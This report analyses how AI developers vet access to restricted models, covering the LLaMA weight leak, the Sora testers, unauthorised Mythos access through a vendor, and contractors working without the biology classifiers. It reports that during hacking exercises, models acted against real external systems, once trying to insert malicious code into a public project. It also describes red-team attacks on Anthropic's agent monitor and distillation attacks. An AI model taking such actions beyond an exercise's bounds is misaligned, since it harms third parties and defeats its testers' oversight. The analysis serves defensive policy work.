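UK Biobank can't recall the files it has already sent out. AI developers can avoid that problem by keeping a model on their own servers, but some outsiders get deeper access to the model than others, which affects how much a developer can take back.

### Three kinds of access

The most common kind is hosted access with fewer safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, and its safeguards block or limit risky requests. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers it only to applicants who pass its checks. An approved user could use Mythos to break into someone else's network, or let an unapproved colleague use the account. Anthropic can close the account,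 but the user keeps whatever the model has already written.

A user could also train another model to imitate thousands of a model's answers, which developers call distillation. Closing the user's account would not affect the new model. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitating model clearly better at high-risk tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's safety review.

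Deeper access lets an outsider study a model's internal workings, train it further or test its safeguards. In early 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A dishonest tester could have used or sold them instead of reporting them. Anthropic can end a tester's access, but the tester will still know about the weaknesses, so Anthropic has to fix them.

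Having a model's weights gives a user more freedom than any other form of access, and the developer can't take them back. Developers therefore guard the weights even from their own staff. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to them and limits how much data can leave its systems. But ai.rud.is reports that these protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, and that Anthropic believes no leading developer could stop them.

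### LLaMA: one leak was enough

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories. Meta reviewed each application individually, looking mainly at the applicant's affiliation and research, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the public internet. Meta does not seem to have named whoever posted them, who may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

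Meta's vetting had to work on everyone it approved, because one leaked copy was enough to defeat the restriction. Suppose Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 1 in 500 chance of passing the files on. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce it only to 63%.

Only the licence barred approved researchers from posting the model's weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks hobbyists were running versions on their laptops. The leak caused no known disaster, and that July Meta let almost anyone download the weights of the next version. The case is therefore good evidence that vetting can't keep a file from spreading, but not of how much harm a leak does.

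### Sora: testers with a grievance

In November 2024, some artists OpenAI had invited to test Sora, its unreleased video generator, put online a tool that let anyone make videos through their access. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary. It suspended early access for all the testers within about three hours.

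OpenAI knew who these people were and had chosen them for their work. Their grievance grew out of the testing programme, so a check at entry could not have found it. The control that should have tied access to the invited person failed. But because the model was on OpenAI's servers, the company could end the misuse the same day, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

### Mythos: a way in through a vendor

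On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find unknown flaws in major software and write working attacks on them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named outside partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations for defensive work.

A handful of people from a private online forum began using Mythos the same day, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had used it regularly since, but not for cybersecurity. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

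Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

The group did not get in through the Glasswing partners, so the case doesn't test how well Anthropic vetted them. The contractor's job was legitimate but gave no reason to use Mythos, and the technical separation between the vendor's work and the restricted model failed. As with the borrowed accounts at UK Biobank, the checks on approved users did not apply to the people who got in.

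*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief, as saying a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The LLaMA calculation supports his general point, although this leak did not come from those companies. Lindner also said that China must already have gained access, but he gave no evidence.

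Anthropic published findings in August that are probably about this case. After an outside tip in April, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, which fits the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report on 21 April. Nobody took the weights or accessed customer data.

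Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about the misuse, whereas UK Biobank took nine days to close its platform. But like UK Biobank, Anthropic seems to have found out from an outsider rather than its own monitoring.

### Fifty thousand contractors without the biology filters

Anthropic disclosed a larger failure on the same vendor platforms. Its models normally run with classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any work by the people Anthropic's vendors hired to talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Together they produced around 133 million exchanges.

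The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic now says that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

This was an accidental test of what happens when vetting is weak and a technical limit is missing. The fault also stopped suspicious requests from being recorded, so Anthropic had to use another model to search the conversations afterwards.

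| Transcripts the search flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 of the 378 deliberate tests. They found a few conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

If the review would have caught every misuser, the rule of three puts the true rate below 3 in 50,000. This suggests very few of these people wanted a biological weapon, but doesn't show that the vendors were good at excluding those who did. Anthropic itself gives the vendors' checks little credit.

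The review also covered only 30 of the 378 transcripts from tests of the safeguards, although Anthropic says a job doing such tests would have been enough to get an attacker in. Its staff found no problems in those 30, but up to about one in ten of the transcripts, or nearly 40, could still contain one. Reading the other 348 would take a few people a few days.

### Approved testers whose models attacked real systems

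Unlike a dataset, an AI model working as an agent can take actions that its user never asked for. This happened in 2026 to testers whom Anthropic had good reason to trust.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times in late July, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious action, according to ai.rud.is, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

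Anthropic had also found three incidents at Irregular, a company that tests its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration that left the models connected to the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the prompts told the models that the environment was simulated and offline. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online and found six that had reached real systems. The earliest dated from April, but neither company noticed the internet connection until additional monitoring revealed it. Anthropic reported the incidents on 30 July.

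Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, while ten in 122 is about one in 12. The exercises and the models differed too much for a fair comparison, but the gap shows that a single rate means little unless readers know what the model could access and what its testers asked it to do.

Vetting the testers could not have prevented any of this, because nobody suggests that they had bad intentions, but a closed network would have. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour at Irregular. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate that claim while the company withholds the logs.

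### What Anthropic checks now

Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in June 2026, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). By late 2026 anyone doing defensive security work could apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | Users |
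|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business details, and a description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking it | Also evidence of genuine testing work, and staff background checks | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

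Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days. For the higher tiers, it prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register of accredited testing firms, to a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. A small firm without an accreditation can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. These requirements would stop a company that exists only on paper, like those the GAO invented to test regulators, but not a criminal group that had set up a real testing firm as a front.

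Other checks rely on applicants' own statements. Organisations attest that they carry out background checks and use secure logins, and red teams confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Once Anthropic approves an organisation, its administrator chooses the users, who in the Red Team and Specialized tiers must belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic therefore vets organisations more than individuals, much as UK Biobank does.

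Anthropic also considers who might end up with the capabilities. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing a company, including the risk that a government could compel it to hand over access and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. Refused applicants can try again after seven days, which is fair to honest people who forgot a document but could also help dishonest ones learn which evidence works.

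Members must normally let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers, for 30 days in the case of Mythos. Anthropic uses these records to look for patterns across many requests that would each look harmless alone. It says this is the only way it caught several attacks made through stolen customer accounts. But some organisations are exempt from data retention and can stay exempt when they join, so Anthropic has much less data to review if one of them misuses the model. It is developing a system that would monitor records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

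Life scientists apply through a separate programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, for advanced biology capabilities.

### OpenAI and the US government

In February 2026 OpenAI launched a programme for security work, which its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* calls an "identity and trust-based framework". In April the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests, to the most thoroughly checked customers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

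In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that the same capability can serve attackers and defenders, so the risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI doesn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and wants objective, increasingly automated checks instead. It also says it may limit access where it can't see how people use the model, for example through another company's platform. This is sensible, because an identity check is less useful when nobody can monitor what the user does afterwards.

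OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made the model's full cybersecurity capabilities available only to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that run critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Customers also confirm on the form that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if somebody sues over use that broke the terms. These conditions are more useful for holding an institution accountable than for predicting what one of its biologists will do.

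OpenAI also keeps some technical limits on vetted users. Under a life sciences programme, it lets its models give more detailed answers on subjects with both good and bad uses, but still blocks anything associated with weapons.

Governments test restricted models and can also restrict them further. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government testing institutes for evaluation. In June 2026, the US government imposed restrictions on Mythos and Fable. According to the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, Amazon had warned officials of a possible way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic said this warning seemed to have prompted the restrictions. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was.

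The vetted organisations lost Mythos 5 too, though the warning was about the safeguards on the public version. Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval. Users can therefore lose hosted access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, and a hospital that relied on Mythos to find flaws in its systems would have had to stop using it.

### Missing figures

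Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it refuses for these programmes, how many approved users later lose access, or how many misuse their access. NIH's list of 38 violations is much more informative, despite its many faults.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts across all its customers between July and December 2025. That total covers every type of violation and doesn't show whether any of the accounts had passed an identity check.

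In September Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and said it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. That is mildly reassuring about the vetted organisations, but relatively few people had Mythos during those months, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected. The offenders used other Claude models, including Opus and Sonnet. Verified security professionals already had reduced safeguards on those models. If Anthropic published how many of the offenders it had verified, outsiders could begin to judge how well its verification works.

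Unlike data holders, developers could also learn how rejected applicants behave. Applicants Anthropic rejects can keep using its ordinary models, and approved organisations can keep ordinary workspaces alongside the special ones. Anthropic could compare how often the two groups try to misuse the same models under the same safeguards. If rejected applicants tried no more often than approved ones, the checks would have little predictive value. But some people would behave well only because they knew Anthropic was watching, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

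Publishing the names of approved organisations would be more controversial. NIH posts each researcher's name and purpose, which let other scientists notice that Bryan Pesta's paper didn't match his application. But criminals could use a public list of everyone with access to Mythos to choose whose accounts to steal. Publishing refusals and revocations without names would avoid this risk.

### Arguments over access by identity

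Supporters of these programmes point out that a filter can only assess the request. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Evžen Wybitul argues that developers should give answers that could be used for good or harm only to verified users, because otherwise they refuse honest people and help some dishonest ones. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues argue for giving defenders better access to cyber capabilities than attackers can get, with tighter control over the most dangerous capabilities.

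The argument for vetting is strongest when a filter would otherwise block nearly everyone with a legitimate need. A tester who has permission to attack a bank's network can't do the job with a model whose filter blocks any discussion of attacks. Vetting makes the model more useful to honest people, but to prevent misuse it must also keep out enough dishonest people, and none of the published figures measure whether it does.

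In the sceptical blog post *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks make on customers. Banks confirm who a customer is, establish what activity is normal for that customer and investigate anything unusual. This approach is harder to apply to security testers, because their normal activity looks like an attack. A bank can ask why a baker has suddenly received a million pounds, but a request to break into a server is routine for a tester.

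Another objection is that attackers can use unrestricted models instead. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, an unrestricted model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, vetting mostly inconveniences honest users. But if unrestricted models lag by even a few months, defenders can use that time to fix flaws before attackers find them. Vetting would then be worthwhile for each new model, but only until unrestricted models catch up.

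### What carries over from data to models

The experience with data applies most directly to model weights, because contracts failed to keep either LLaMA's weights or the files downloaded from UK Biobank private. A developer that wants to share dangerous weights with vetted researchers would do better to have them work on the developer's own computers, as data holders now do.

The lessons about monitoring and borrowed accounts also seem to apply to hosted models. The low rate of malice among data researchers is a less reliable guide, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is more tempting to criminals than most research data. The known cases don't yet show more malice. The Sora testers were protesting, and the people who gained access to Mythos were reportedly curious. But malicious cases may be missing from the record, since a skilled attacker would be less likely to contact a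 journalist.

The harm from a single session also differs, because the developer can sometimes reduce it afterwards. Suppose an approved user gets a model to write an attack on hospital software, and the developer closes the account the same day. The user still has the attack, but if the developer has logs, it can see which flaw the model found and warn the software's maker. Once the maker releases a fix, the attack stops working wherever hospitals install it. A leaked genome can't be fixed this way. There may be no fix for advice on making a pathogen either, which is a good reason to keep the weapons filters on even for vetted biologists.

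Output checks work poorly for restricted AI models, because a developer can't tell from a request to test a network whether the user has permission. The hospital that emailed its staff had a similar problem and solved it with a list of who was treating each patient. A developer could ask testers to register the systems they are allowed to attack and prove they control those systems, for example by placing a code on the server. Software could then flag or block attempts to attack anything else. This would work for a company testing its own website, but not for a researcher looking for flaws in a program that runs on millions of other people's computers. Finding such flaws is some of the most valuable defensive work these models do.
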